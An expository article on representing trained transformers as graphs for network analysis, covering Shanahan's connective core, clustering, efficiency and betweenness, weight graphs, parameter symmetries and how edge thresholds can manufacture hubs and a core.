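# Choosing and thresholding graphs to represent a trained transformer for network analysis

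## What a connective core is and what a graph of a transformer needs

Network analysis represents a system as a graph, a set of nodes with edges joining some pairs, and measures that graph. Neuroscientists began using it at the end of the 1990s to study the wiring of brains. Researchers have since applied it to transformers, the neural networks behind current large language models, to look for the structures reported in brain studies. These include hubs (nodes with unusually many or unusually important connections), small-world organisation (tight local clusters with short routes between them) and a connective core, a densely interconnected, central set of nodes through which the rest of the network communicates.

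To represent a trained transformer as a graph, however, someone has to choose what counts as a node and what counts as an edge, because the model itself is a large collection of numbers and a procedure for applying them to text. Different choices produce different graphs of the same model, and a core can be present in some of them and absent from others.

Neither of two recent studies establishes whether a transformer has a connective core. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, used the individual entries of a model's internal vectors as nodes and joined entries whose values rose and fell together. They reported a stable set of highly connected hubs in models of the Qwen2.5 family, which might suggest a core. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, used attention heads, which are much larger parts, and joined heads with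 similar activity. In Llama-3.2-3B, the heads that mattered most for performance mostly connected within their own group, which might suggest the opposite. Among the quarter of heads most important to performance, 89.3% scored at or below the median on a "bridge" measure of how evenly a head spreads its connections across groups, compared with 36.9% of the rest. These findings do not contradict each other, because the studies used different nodes, edges and models.

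### Shanahan's claim about brains

The term "connective core" comes from Murray Shanahan, who wanted to know how a brain could implement global workspace theory. In that theory, proposed by Bernard Baars, a mind consists of many specialist processes that run in parallel and mostly have local effects. These processes compete for access to a shared workspace, and the winners influence all the others. Only processing that goes through the workspace is conscious.

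Shanahan (2010), in *Embodiment and the Inner Life*, proposed that a particular pattern of connections could perform the workspace's function. *The Brain's Connective Core and its Role in Animal Cognition* (Shanahan, 2012) defines the core as a small set of hub nodes that are central to the whole network and richly connected to each other. It gives the core three roles. Activity in the core can reach most of the brain in a few steps (broadcast). Any two processes can influence each other through it (coupling). Because its capacity is limited, coalitions of processes must compete for it, and the winner shuts the others out (competition).

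The argument for the coupling role is that hubs reduce the wiring needed to connect many processes. Linking each of 1,000 processes directly to every other takes 499,500 links. If each process instead has a single link to one of ten hubs, and the hubs are all linked to each other, 1,045 links are enough, and no two processes are more than three steps apart.

Studies of real brains have found evidence for such a structure. Shanahan drew on a map by Hagmann and colleagues, who divided the human cortex into 66 regions and found six modules connected by 12 hubs along the midline. He later helped find a core of five hub regions in the pigeon brain, reported in *Large-scale network organization in the avian forebrain* (2013).

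*Core-Periphery Structure in Networks* (Rombach, Porter and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes a core from an ordinary cluster, or community. Nodes within either group connect densely to each other, but core nodes also connect reasonably well to the periphery, while community nodes connect only sparsely to the rest of the network. A core node does not need many connections, because a node can be central simply by lying on the shortest paths between other nodes. *Knotty-Centrality* (Shanahan and Wildie, 2012) introduces a score for such nodes, which the older "rich club" measure of links among high-degree nodes can miss.

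Two details of Shanahan's original proposal matter for transformers. First, the definition of the core has a free parameter. When edges have weights, the core consists of the hubs plus any node joined to a hub by an edge heavier than some threshold θ, so the size of the core depends on θ. Second, the hypothesis is both that the brain has a core capable of spreading influence globally and that only one coalition can occupy it at a time. A static graph can support at most the first part, because the second concerns what happens over time.

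### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token occupies a position, and at every position the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. Its length is 768 in Pythia-160M and 5,120 in Qwen2.5-14B, two of the models that Zheng and colleagues studied. The vector starts out as an encoding of the token itself. A stack of layers then modifies it, and each layer holds a number of attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron). Leaving out a rescaling step, a typical layer does this to the stream $x$:

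$$x' = x + \sum_h \mathrm{head}_h(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \mathrm{MLP}(x')$$

The heads carry information between positions. A head computes a query vector for each position and compares it with a key vector from every position it can attend to. The comparison scores, rescaled to sum to one, are the attention weights. The head then uses these weights to add a weighted sum of vectors computed from those positions to the stream. In language models that generate text, a causal mask sets the weight on every later position to zero, so each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions.

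The MLP works on one position at a time. It contains thousands of neurons, each of which computes a single number from the stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result back to the stream. Zheng and colleagues use "neuron" differently, to mean an entry of the model's hidden-state vector. It is often convenient to treat a whole head or a whole MLP layer as one node, and "component" will mean either.

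Shanahan reasons that one brain region can directly influence another only if a physical connection joins them, so a brain's wiring map is good evidence of where influence flows. The same inference is unreliable for a transformer, because whatever a component adds to the stream remains there for every later layer to read. Each component therefore has a path to every component in later layers, even before training. If there is a core, it has to show up in how strongly components use these paths, since the paths' existence doesn't single out any component.

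The direction of influence is another difficulty. A core is supposed to gather influence from the whole network and send it back to the whole network, but within one pass through a transformer, influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones. A component in the middle can receive influence from the layers before it and pass it on to the layers after it. It can affect earlier layers only through the output, when the model emits a token that becomes part of the next input. Many standard graph measures assume undirected edges, and a graph built to suit them does not show this constraint.

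### Measuring a graph

In a graph of $N$ nodes, $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$. The degree $k_i$ of node $i$ is the number of its edges, and its strength is the sum of their absolute weights, $s_i = \sum_j |w_{ij}|$. Density is the share of the $N(N-1)/2$ possible edges that are present.

The clustering coefficient tells how far a node's neighbours are also neighbours of each other. If $e_i$ edges run among the neighbours of node $i$, then

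$$C_i = \frac{2e_i}{k_i(k_i-1)}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i C_i$$

with $C_i = 0$ for a node that has fewer than two neighbours. The shortest path between two nodes is the route with the fewest edges, and $\mathrm{dist}(i,j)$ is the number of edges on it. Global efficiency averages the inverse of that distance over all pairs:

$$E = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{1}{\mathrm{dist}(i,j)}$$

A pair with no route between them adds zero, which is the practical advantage of efficiency over mean path length: a single isolated node makes the latter infinite. Betweenness measures how much traffic a node would carry if everything took the shortest route. With $\sigma_{jk}$ the number of shortest paths between $j$ and $k$, and $\sigma_{jk}(i)$ the number of those that pass through $i$,

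$$b_i = \sum_{j<k;\; j,k\neq i}\frac{\sigma_{jk}(i)}{\sigma_{jk}}$$

A module, or community, is a set of nodes that are densely connected to each other and sparsely connected to the rest of the graph. A hub that links modules is a connector hub, and one that connects mainly to nodes in its own module is a provincial hub.

A five-node graph illustrates all of this. Pairs 1–2 and 4–5 have weight 0.9, node 3 has an edge of weight 0.6 to each of the other nodes, and the four remaining pairs have weight 0.2. Keeping only edges with weight at least 0.5 leaves six of the ten possible edges, a density of 0.6. These six edges form two triangles that share node 3.

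Node 3 has degree 4 and strength 2.4, and each of the other nodes has degree 2 and strength 1.5. Only two of the six pairs of node 3's neighbours are joined by an edge, so its clustering is 1/3. Every other node has clustering 1, so the average is 13/15, or about 0.87. Six pairs of nodes are one step apart and four are two steps apart, so the efficiency is (6 + 4 × ½)/10 = 0.8. The shortest paths between those last four pairs all pass through node 3, so it has betweenness 4 and every other node has betweenness 0.

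Is a clustering of 0.87 high? That depends on what one would get by chance, and the small-world index builds the comparison in. Huang and colleagues write it as

$$\mathrm{SWI} = \frac{C}{C_{\mathrm{rand}}}\cdot\frac{E}{E_{\mathrm{rand}}}$$

where the subscript marks the average over randomised graphs. (An older form divides by relative path length instead.) A value well above 1 usually means that the graph is more clustered than chance while its routes are about as short. For scale, Bassett and Bullmore (2016), in *Small-World Brain Networks Revisited*, give the 302-neuron nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* a clustering of about 5.6 times the random value and a path length of about 1.18 times, which comes to an index of roughly 4.7 in the older form.

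Random graphs with five nodes and six edges don't need to be sampled, because there are only 210 ways to place the edges among the ten pairs of nodes, and these produce only six distinct shapes.

| Shape | Number of graphs | Clustering | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four nodes all joined, one isolated | 5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Square with a triangle on one side | 60 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Two triangles sharing an edge, fifth node hanging from an unshared corner | 60 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
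| Two triangles sharing an edge, fifth node hanging from a shared corner | 60 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Two triangles sharing one node (the example) | 15 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Two nodes, each joined to the same three others | 10 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

When each shape is weighted by its count, the average clustering is exactly 0.5 and the average efficiency is 0.79. The example's index is therefore (0.867/0.5) × (0.8/0.790), or 1.75.

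### Four decisions

The figure of 1.75 depends on four choices: what the nodes are, what an edge measures, which edges to keep, and what to compare the result with. Anyone who builds a graph from a transformer makes these choices, even if they don't realize it.

The nodes might be token positions, entries of the residual stream, MLP neurons or whole components, and the choice affects the graph's density. Bassett and Bullmore point out that a nervous system divided into just two large nodes is bound to have a density of 100%, and that the density falls as the division gets finer. Two graphs that divide the same model more or less finely will therefore differ in density and in everything that depends on it.

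For edges, neuroscientists distinguish three kinds of connectivity. Structural connectivity is the physical wiring. Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between the activities of two nodes. Causal connectivity is the influence one node has on another, which researchers establish by changing the first and observing the second. None of these guarantees the others. Shanahan notes that a fibre tract between two regions does not prove that influence passes along it, and that correlated activity is a more direct sign of actual influence but does not indicate potential influence. In a transformer, two heads in the same layer can have closely matched activity because they read the same residual stream, although neither receives the other's output within that layer.

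Most network analysis of transformers uses one of four kinds of graph. A weight graph takes its edges from the trained parameters alone, so it describes structure. An activation-correlation graph joins units whose activities are statistically similar over a set of inputs, so it describes function. An attention graph has token positions as nodes and attention weights as edges. An attribution graph has edges that estimate how much one node contributed to another on a given input, so it aims to describe causation. Attention graphs fit poorly into the division between structure, function and causation, because an attention weight measures how heavily one position drew on another but does not show whether the information it drew had any effect.

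Graphs with the same nodes can still define their edges differently. Huang and colleagues build a graph over attention heads from the similarity of their activity, while *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) builds one from a score for the interaction between each pair of heads. For a claim about a core, the choice of edges is probably the most important of the four choices. Shanahan counts a direct connection from one process to another only where the first can influence the second without a third in between. His core is therefore a claim about influence, and he could infer it from anatomy only because brain anatomy limits which processes can influence which others. A dense central cluster in a similarity graph is a group of units that behave alike, but similarity alone cannot show whether other units communicate through it.

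Most measured weights are not zero, so without a threshold the graph is usually close to complete. Some researchers keep every edge above a fixed weight, while others, including Huang and colleagues, keep a fixed share of the strongest edges. According to Bassett and Bullmore, brain-imaging studies commonly end up with densities of 5–30%, though Zheng and colleagues went as low as 1% in some tests. In the five-node example, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 leaves only the edges 1–2 and 4–5, so the hub, node 3, becomes isolated. Lowering it to 0.1 keeps all ten edges, which gives every node degree 4 and zero betweenness. Node 3 is a hub only when the cut-off is above 0.2 and at most 0.6.

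The choice of null model, the randomised version of the network used for comparison, matters just as much. The 1.75 came from a null model that kept only the number of nodes and edges. Huang and colleagues use a stricter one, which swaps edges while keeping every node's degree the same. In the example, node 3 has degree 4, so it must stay joined to all the other nodes, and each of those needs one more connection. They can pair up in three ways, each of which gives two triangles sharing node 3. Every randomised graph therefore has the same clustering and efficiency as the original, and the index drops from 1.75 to exactly 1. The stricter null model also cannot be used to test whether node 3 has an unusually high degree, because node 3 has degree 4 in every randomised copy.

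## Weight graphs and why dense layers make degree uninformative

A weight graph uses only a model's parameters, so a researcher can build one without running the model on any text. The natural first step is to count each node's connections, as with a wiring map of a brain. In a transformer, every unit of a given type has the same number of connections, because the layer sizes determine that number.

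A transformer's weight matrices are dense, meaning every input has a weight to every output. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) turns each matrix into a graph with an edge from every input node to every output node, and labels each edge with the corresponding matrix entry. The paper uses these graphs to train other neural networks on the weights of language models, for tasks such as detecting whether a model has been fine-tuned, so the graphs have to include every parameter. If a matrix has $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs, each input node has degree $n$ and each output node has degree $m$, whatever the weights are.

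GPT-2 small has a residual stream of 768 entries and 12 layers, each with an MLP of 3,072 neurons. Each neuron has one input weight and one output weight for every entry of the stream, so all 36,864 neurons have degree 1,536. Training almost never makes a weight exactly zero, so the neurons keep the degree they had before training. Shuffling the weights would not change it either. No neuron can therefore be a hub by degree, and the rich-club measure has no high-degree nodes to start from.

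### Two graphs of the same model

Clustering and betweenness depend on triangles and paths as well as on degree, but if we keep every edge and ignore the weights, they reflect only how the layers are connected. There are two plausible ways to connect a model's $L$ layers of $n$ nodes each. In a layered graph, each unit links only to the units in the next layer, as in a plain feed-forward network. In a residual-path graph, each component links to every component in later layers, because they all share the residual stream.

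In the layered graph, edges only connect nodes in adjacent layers. Two neighbours of the same node are either in the same layer or two layers apart, so no edge connects them and the clustering coefficient is 0.

Betweenness takes slightly more work. Let $i$ be a node in layer $l$, and count only paths that run forwards. A shortest path from an earlier node to a later one visits one node in each layer in between, and since all the nodes of a layer have the same edges, a share $1/n$ of those paths goes through $i$. There are $(l-1)n$ possible starting nodes and $(L-l)n$ possible end nodes, which gives

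$$b_i = (l-1)n\cdot(L-l)n\cdot\frac{1}{n} = (l-1)(L-l)\,n$$

With 12 layers, a node in layer 6 scores $30n$, a node in layer 2 scores $10n$, and nodes in the first and last layers score 0. Someone looking for a connective core would find a highly central group in the middle of the model. They would find the same group in an untrained model, because the formula depends only on depth and width.

The residual-path graph gives almost the opposite picture. A node's neighbours are now all $(L-1)n$ nodes outside its own layer, and two of those neighbours share an edge unless they happen to be in the same layer. Clustering is therefore

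$$C = \frac{(L-2)\,n}{(L-1)\,n-1}$$

which is about 0.9 for 12 layers. Directed betweenness is 0 for every node. If two nodes are in different layers, an edge already connects them, so the shortest path needs no intermediary. If they are in the same layer, no forward path connects them at all.

The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12, give these values:

| Measure, with every edge kept | Layered graph | Residual-path graph |
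|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,584 | 9,504 |
| Density | 0.15 | 0.92 |
| Degree | 12 in the first and last layers, 24 elsewhere | 132 everywhere |
| Clustering | 0 | 0.92 |
| Efficiency, ignoring direction | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Directed betweenness in layer 2 | 120 | 0 |
| Directed betweenness in layer 6 | 360 | 0 |

A random graph has an expected clustering roughly equal to its density. The density here is 0.92, so the clustering of 0.92 isn't evidence of small-world structure either.

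For a transformer, the residual-path graph is the more accurate of the two. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) uses a version with a separate copy of each component at every token position. Three edges run from each component to every later head, one each for the head's queries, keys and values. For one set of short test sentences, the graph averages about 593,000 edges in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B.

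Depth still matters in this graph, though. Every head has 132 edges, but a head in layer 2 has 12 incoming and 120 outgoing, while a head in layer 6 has 60 incoming and 72 outgoing. A connective core has to both gather influence and send it out. A score that multiplies the number of incoming edges by the number of outgoing edges equals $(l-1)(L-l)n^2$, which peaks in the middle layers, just as betweenness did in the layered graph.

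Ignoring direction removes this bias but introduces paths that don't exist in the model. In the undirected residual-path graph, two heads in the same layer are connected by two steps through a head in another layer, and one of those steps always runs backwards. With $n$ heads per layer, these impossible paths give every head a betweenness of $(n-1)/2$, or 5.5 in GPT-2 small.

### What edge weights add

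If every unit has the same edges, any difference between units has to come from the weights. The simplest weighted measure is strength, the sum of the weights on a node's edges. In *The architecture of complex weighted networks*, Barrat, Barthélémy and colleagues showed when strength adds information to degree. If weights are unrelated to the degrees of the nodes they connect, the average strength of nodes with a given degree is that degree times the average weight, so strength adds nothing. They found roughly this among co-authoring scientists. Among airports, strength grew as about the 1.5th power of degree, because airports with more connections also had busier routes. Dense layers differ from both networks because their units all have the same degree, so any variation in strength comes from the weights.

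Not every weighted measure gains from this. Barrat and colleagues also defined a weighted clustering coefficient, in which a triangle counts for more when the edges from the node to its two neighbours are heavy:

$$c_i^w = \frac{1}{s_i(k_i-1)}\sum_{j,h}\frac{w_{ij}+w_{ih}}{2}\,a_{ij}a_{ih}a_{jh}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is 1 if an edge joins $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. The layered graph has no triangles, so the sum is 0 for any weights. In the residual-path graph, each neighbour $j$ of node $i$ forms triangles with $i$ and $(L-2)n$ other neighbours of $i$. The sum is therefore $s_i(L-2)n$, the strength cancels, and the result is again $(L-2)n/((L-1)n-1)$. A coefficient of 0.92 computed from a model's real weights would therefore depend only on the number and size of the layers.

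For whole attention heads, it isn't obvious what the weight of an edge should be, since no single parameter links one head to another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, proposed a score for it. They describe each head by two matrices. $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ combines its query and key weights and determines where the head attends. $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ combines its value and output weights and determines what the head copies from there. An earlier head can affect a later one by changing its queries, its keys or its values, and there is a composition score for each. For head 1 affecting the keys of head 2, the score is

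$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\,W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\rVert_F\;\lVert W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score for queries uses the transpose of $W_{QK}^{(2)}$, and the score for values uses $W_{OV}^{(2)}$ instead. If head 1 writes only to directions of the stream that head 2 ignores, the product of the matrices is zero and so is the score.

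Two unrelated heads do not score zero, however. Suppose $A$ and $B$ are any two $d \times d$ matrices and $B$ has a random orientation relative to $A$. On average, a random rotation spreads the output of $B$ evenly over all $d$ directions, so the expected value of $BB^\top$ is $\lVert B\rVert_F^2/d$ times the identity matrix. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert AB\rVert_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}\!\left(A^\top A\;\mathbb{E}[BB^\top]\right) = \frac{\lVert A\rVert_F^2\,\lVert B\rVert_F^2}{d}$$

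and the score comes out near $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.036 for a stream of 768 entries. There is also a practical ceiling. A head in GPT-2 small works with 64 directions, and if two heads use the same 64 directions equally, their score is $1/\sqrt{64}$, or 0.125. Only heads dominated by a few directions can go higher.

The random value matters when the scores are added up. In a model of GPT-2 small's size with random weights, a head in layer 2 would have a total incoming strength of 12 × 0.036, or 0.43, and a head in layer 12 would have 132 × 0.036, or 4.8. Elhage and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the average score of random matrices of the same shape, which leaves both heads near 0. The correct amount to subtract depends on the score. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) derives the random value for the cosine similarity between the matrices $W_V^\top W_V$ of two heads.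 With GPT-2 small's dimensions, it is about 64/833, or 0.077, which is more than twice 0.036.

Composition scores have identified at least one real mechanism. Elhage and colleagues studied a small model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. The scores connected a first-layer head that attends to the previous token with several second-layer heads through their keys. Those second-layer heads were induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. This requires keys that carry information about the preceding token, which the first-layer head supplies.

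The same diagram also shows how easily a weight graph can change. In the first version, only this first-layer head had significant connections to the second layer. The team later found that their code had multiplied the matrices in the wrong order before taking the norm. In the corrected diagram, two of the induction heads also rely on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens.

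Two heads can communicate even if their score is low. *Talking Heads* (2024) found cases in GPT-2 small where one head influences another through only one or two dimensions of the residual stream. If two heads share one of their 64 directions and are otherwise unrelated, their score rises only from 0.036 to about 0.039. The later head could depend completely on a signal in that shared direction, and the edge would still have one of the lowest scores in the graph.

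### One model, many sets of weights

A deeper problem is that a model's weights can change, sometimes drastically, without changing any output. If a measure on the weight graph changes with them, it depends on more than what the model computes.

Many current models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use gated MLPs. A neuron in a gated MLP has two reading vectors, $g$ (the gate) and $u$ (the up-projection), and one writing vector, $v$ (its part of the down-projection). It adds the following to the stream:

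$$v\cdot\phi(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x)$$

Although $\phi$ is nonlinear, $u$ enters linearly, so multiplying $u$ by any nonzero number $c$ and dividing $v$ by $c$ leaves the result unchanged. If the weights in $u$ and $v$ each have a total strength of 1, choosing $c = 10$ raises their combined strength from 2 to 10.1. The neuron then looks about five times as well connected, even though it computes the same thing. Choosing $c = -1$ reverses the sign of every weight in both vectors. The product of their lengths, $\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert$, is the same for every $c$.

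GPT-2's neurons have no gate, and their activation function, GELU, does not allow this rescaling. ReLU, a simpler activation function, allows it for positive $c$. Wolanowsky and colleagues note that some activation functions have such symmetries, but they leave these symmetries out of their graph construction.

Attention heads have a larger freedom of the same kind. A head's queries and keys affect the model only through $W_{QK}$, and its values and outputs only through $W_{OV}$. Wolanowsky and colleagues note that you can multiply $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix and compensate in $W_K$, and do the same with $W_V$ and $W_O$. Models that encode position by rotating queries and keys allow fewer changes to $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Such a change would make a graph whose nodes are the 64 entries of a head's query vector look completely different without changing the model's behavior.

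The residual stream can be rotated too, as Elhage and colleagues observe, provided that every matrix that reads from it or writes to it rotates along with it. If $R$ is a rotation and the stream becomes $Rx$, each reading matrix $W$ becomes $WR^\top$, and

$$WR^\top R x = Wx$$

so every component receives the same input as before. The one obstacle is the rescaling step that precedes each read. In many recent models, this step divides the stream by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. A rotation does not change the size of a vector, so the division causes no trouble. The gains do, because they belong to particular entries. But multiplying each column of the next reading matrix by the corresponding gain has the same effect as applying the gains to the stream, so one can absorb them into that matrix first and then rotate. GPT-2 also subtracts the mean of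 the entries, which is a fixed linear operation that one can absorb into the neighbouring weights in a similar way.

Suppose a neuron reads from a stream with two entries and has weights 3 and 4, so its strength is 7. Rotating the stream so that the first axis points along the neuron's reading vector changes the weights to 5 and 0, and the strength drops to 5. In 768 dimensions, a neuron with a reading vector of length 1 can have an incoming strength anywhere from 1 to 27.7. Even the number of entries a neuron reads from depends on the choice of axes, because for any one neuron, some rotation reduces its 768 incoming edges to one.

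These symmetries affect possible nodes differently:

| Node | Rescaling a gated neuron | Changing coordinates inside a head | Rotating the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry of the residual stream | Node survives; its edge weights change | Node survives; its edge weights change | Node does not survive |
| Entry of a query, key or value vector | No effect | Node does not survive | Node survives; its edge weights change |
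| MLP neuron | Node survives; its edge weights change | No effect | Node survives; its edge weights change |
| Attention head, with composition scores as edges | No effect | Node and edges survive | Node and edges survive |
| MLP layer, with scores from its raw matrices as edges | Node survives; its edge weights change | No effect | Node and edges survive |

The entries for heads and MLP layers under rotation assume that the gains are already part of the reading matrices. Otherwise, one can also double a gain and halve the weights that follow it without changing what the model computes, as Wolanowsky and colleagues also mention.

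Residual-stream entries are the least secure choice of node, and Zheng and colleagues used them when they reported hubs in Qwen2.5. Training may favour the original axes over others, since common training algorithms adjust each parameter separately. If so, a hub among the entries might be a real property of the trained model. But one would have to show that training favours those axes, because nothing in the architecture distinguishes them.

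MLP neurons are safer nodes, as long as the edges connect them to each other and not to stream entries. Elhage and colleagues call the product of one layer's writing weights and a later layer's reading weights "virtual weights". For two neurons, the virtual weight is the dot product of the earlier one's writing vector and the later one's reading vector. Rotating the stream does not change it, and dividing it by the two vectors' lengths removes the effect of rescaling, apart from the sign. In GPT-2 small, the resulting graph has about 623 million edges, which aren't independent because they all come from about 57 million parameters.

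### What studies of weight graphs have found

Researchers applied network analysis to small image classifiers before transformers. In *Characterizing Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks via Complex Networks*, La Malfa et al. (2021) trained hundreds to thousands of networks to recognise handwritten digits and sorted them into ten groups by accuracy, with at least 50 networks in each. The networks were either fully connected or convolutional, and all had four layers and used ReLU. Within each layer, the team measured the weights, the strength of each node, and the "layer fluctuation", which is the standard deviation of the strengths.

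The distribution of individual weights barely distinguished accurate networks from inaccurate ones. The distribution of node strength, the signed sum of the weights at a node, distinguished them better. It started out clustered around zero and spread out as accuracy rose, developing heavy tails and, in a few layers, two separate peaks. Because the sum is signed, large positive and negative weights at the same node cancel out. If the weights at a node were independent, the spread of these sums would grow only in proportion to the spread of the weights. A spread that grows faster suggests that weights at the same node have come to share a sign, which the distribution of individual weights cannot show.

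The pattern did not hold in fully connected networks that started from weights ten times larger, where the most accurate networks had less spread than the trend would suggest. The networks also used ReLU, so the rescaling described above could change each node's strength, which makes the strength of any single node hard to interpret. Comparing networks that started from the same distribution and trained in the same way probably limits this problem.

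La Malfa and colleagues also cite earlier work by Scabini and Bruno, which found that structural measures of fully connected networks correlated strongly with classification performance. Such correlations show that training changes the weight graph in measurable ways, but not that other nodes communicate through the strongest nodes.

More recent work suggests that where the positive and negative weights are matters more than any count per node. In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) gave each node two degrees, one for positive weights and one for negative weights. This makes degree informative again, because the two degrees must add up to the layer width but can divide it in any proportion. Chance alone produces some variation. A neuron with 768 weights of random sign would have 384 positive ones on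 average, with a standard deviation of about 14.

One experiment shuffled the weights of small networks trained to tell two digits apart. For an easy pair of digits, accuracy stayed high when only the sizes of the weights were shuffled and every edge kept its sign. When the signs were moved too, accuracy fell to chance, although every node kept its positive and negative degrees. So two networks can have the same positive and negative degrees at every node even though only one of them works.

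The same study also tested a transformer, DistilBERT, on finding names in text after shuffling the weights in one layer at a time. Shuffling magnitudes among weights of the same sign had almost no effect in the later layers. Performance stayed reasonable even after a shuffle that preserved only the overall share of positive weights, although the same shuffle had reduced the small networks to chance. Jankowski and colleagues attribute this to the residual connections, which carry information past the damaged layer. If they are right, striking structure in one layer's weights may matter much less in a transformer than in a plain feed-forward network.

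Two other recent studies report graph structure in the weights of language models, though neither graph could show a connective core in a standard transformer. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) reports heavy-tailed connection weights and strong modules in a graph of neurons, but in a new architecture designed to resemble a brain. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) builds a graph from token embeddings, the vectors that represent the items in a model's vocabulary. After thresholding, the degrees are heavy-tailed in all six models, and at least 99 of the 100 best-connected tokens in each model contain no letter or digit. However, the nodes are vocabulary items, and a model doesn't send information between its parts through them.

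The closest thing to a hub among a transformer's components comes from Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*. They object that the composition score gives too much weight to a head's few largest directions, and they replace it with a measure of how far the directions that one head writes to overlap with those that another head reads from. If $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_{64}$ are the angles between the two sets of directions, taken from the best-matching pair to the worst, the projection kernel is

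$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_i$$

The overlap score runs from 0 for no overlap to 64 for complete overlap. For random directions in GPT-2 small, its average is $64^2/768$, or 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 0.11. Yamagiwa and colleagues warn against using this random baseline as a significance test, because the scores did not match the predicted spread even for the type of comparison between attention heads that looked most random.

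Across all 9,504 pairs of heads, the new measure ranks edges much as the composition score does, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations drop to between −0.25 and 0.19. Both measures give low scores to much the same edges, but they rank the strongest edges, which determine the hubs, differently.

With the projection kernel, L4H7 (layer 4, head 7, both counted from zero) stands out. Many earlier heads write to directions that it reads for its values, and many later heads read from directions that it writes to. This is what one would hope to see in a core. Depth might explain part of it. Yamagiwa and colleagues rank heads by how often they receive or send the strongest edges, and acknowledge that these rankings don't correct for how many heads come before or after each one. Layer 4 is the fifth of twelve, close to where the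 depth formula peaks. But the other eleven heads in that layer have the same advantage, so depth alone cannot explain why L4H7 stands out among them.

The head's behavior gives less support to the idea of a core. L4H7 is an "identity head", meaning that each position attends almost entirely to itself, so the head moves very little information between tokens. Yamagiwa and colleagues suggest that it could relay information to later layers, but they note that the residual stream already carries information forward without it, and they have not separated the two contributions. They first noticed L4H7 in a diagram of the 20 strongest edges for each type of connection, about 0.2% of the possible edges, and found that a diagram with 30 per type was already much denser.

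## How a threshold on weights can create hubs and a core

When every edge is present, degree can't distinguish one attention head or neuron from another. A threshold makes the degrees differ, but the differences depend on both the weights and the rule for keeping edges. Under several common rules, even random weights produce hubs and a dense core.

### One cut-off for the whole graph

The simplest rule is an absolute cut-off, which keeps an edge if its absolute weight exceeds some number $t$. The number of edges it keeps can vary. For example, if a model's weights had a Gaussian distribution and all grew by 20% during training, a cut-off that used to keep 1% of them would now keep 3.2%, although their relative sizes had not changed.

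Fixing the density avoids this by keeping a set share of edges, strongest first, so that a trained model and a random one have the same number of edges. *Analyzing complex functional brain networks* (2013) also describes rules that fix the average degree $k$ or the ratio $\log N/\log k$, and notes that researchers have not agreed on a best method. These rules are equivalent to fixing the density only when the graphs are the same size. With the ratio set to 2.5, a graph of 144 heads has an average degree of 7.3 and a density of 5.1%, while a graph of GPT-2 small's 36,864 MLP neurons has an average degree of 67 and a density of 0.18%.

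None of these rules considers which nodes an edge belongs to. Suppose all weights are random draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0. For most neurons the standard deviation, or scale, is 1, and for a few it is 1.2. The share of weights that a neuron of scale $s$ keeps is

$$P(|w|>t) = 2\left[1-\Phi(t/s)\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. A cut-off of 2.58 keeps 1% of an ordinary neuron's weights. For the larger neurons, the same cut-off is only 2.15 standard deviations from zero, so it keeps 3.2%.

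In the graph of virtual weights between neurons, if the writing and reading vectors point in random directions, the scale of an edge is proportional to the product of their lengths. If both vectors are 20% longer, the scale is 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44 times as large. If we call the neurons with longer vectors the core and the rest the periphery, the densities are as follows.

| Cut-off | Periphery–periphery | Core–periphery | Core–core |
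|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 | 10% | 17% | 25% |
| 2.58 | 1% | 3.2% | 7.4% |
| 3.29 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.2% |

This matches Rombach and colleagues' description of a core, but here the pattern comes from scale alone.

A stricter cut-off makes the problem worse. In a mostly peripheral graph, a core neuron has 1.7 times the degree of an ordinary one at the first cut-off, 3.2 times at the second and 6.1 times at the third. For large $t$ the ratio is approximately

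$$s\,\exp\!\left[\frac{t^2}{2}\left(1-\frac{1}{s^2}\right)\right]$$

which has no upper limit as $t$ rises. Someone who raises the threshold to remove noise will therefore see the hubs become more prominent.

A simple significance test would not reveal the problem. A neuron in GPT-2 small has 1,536 weights, so at a 1% cut-off an ordinary neuron should keep about 15, with a standard deviation of 3.9. A neuron of scale 1.2 should keep about 49, which is 8.6 standard deviations higher, so it is clearly a hub compared with a null model that shuffles weights among all neurons. Its weights are larger than average, but only by 20%, while it has more than three times as many connections in the thresholded graph.

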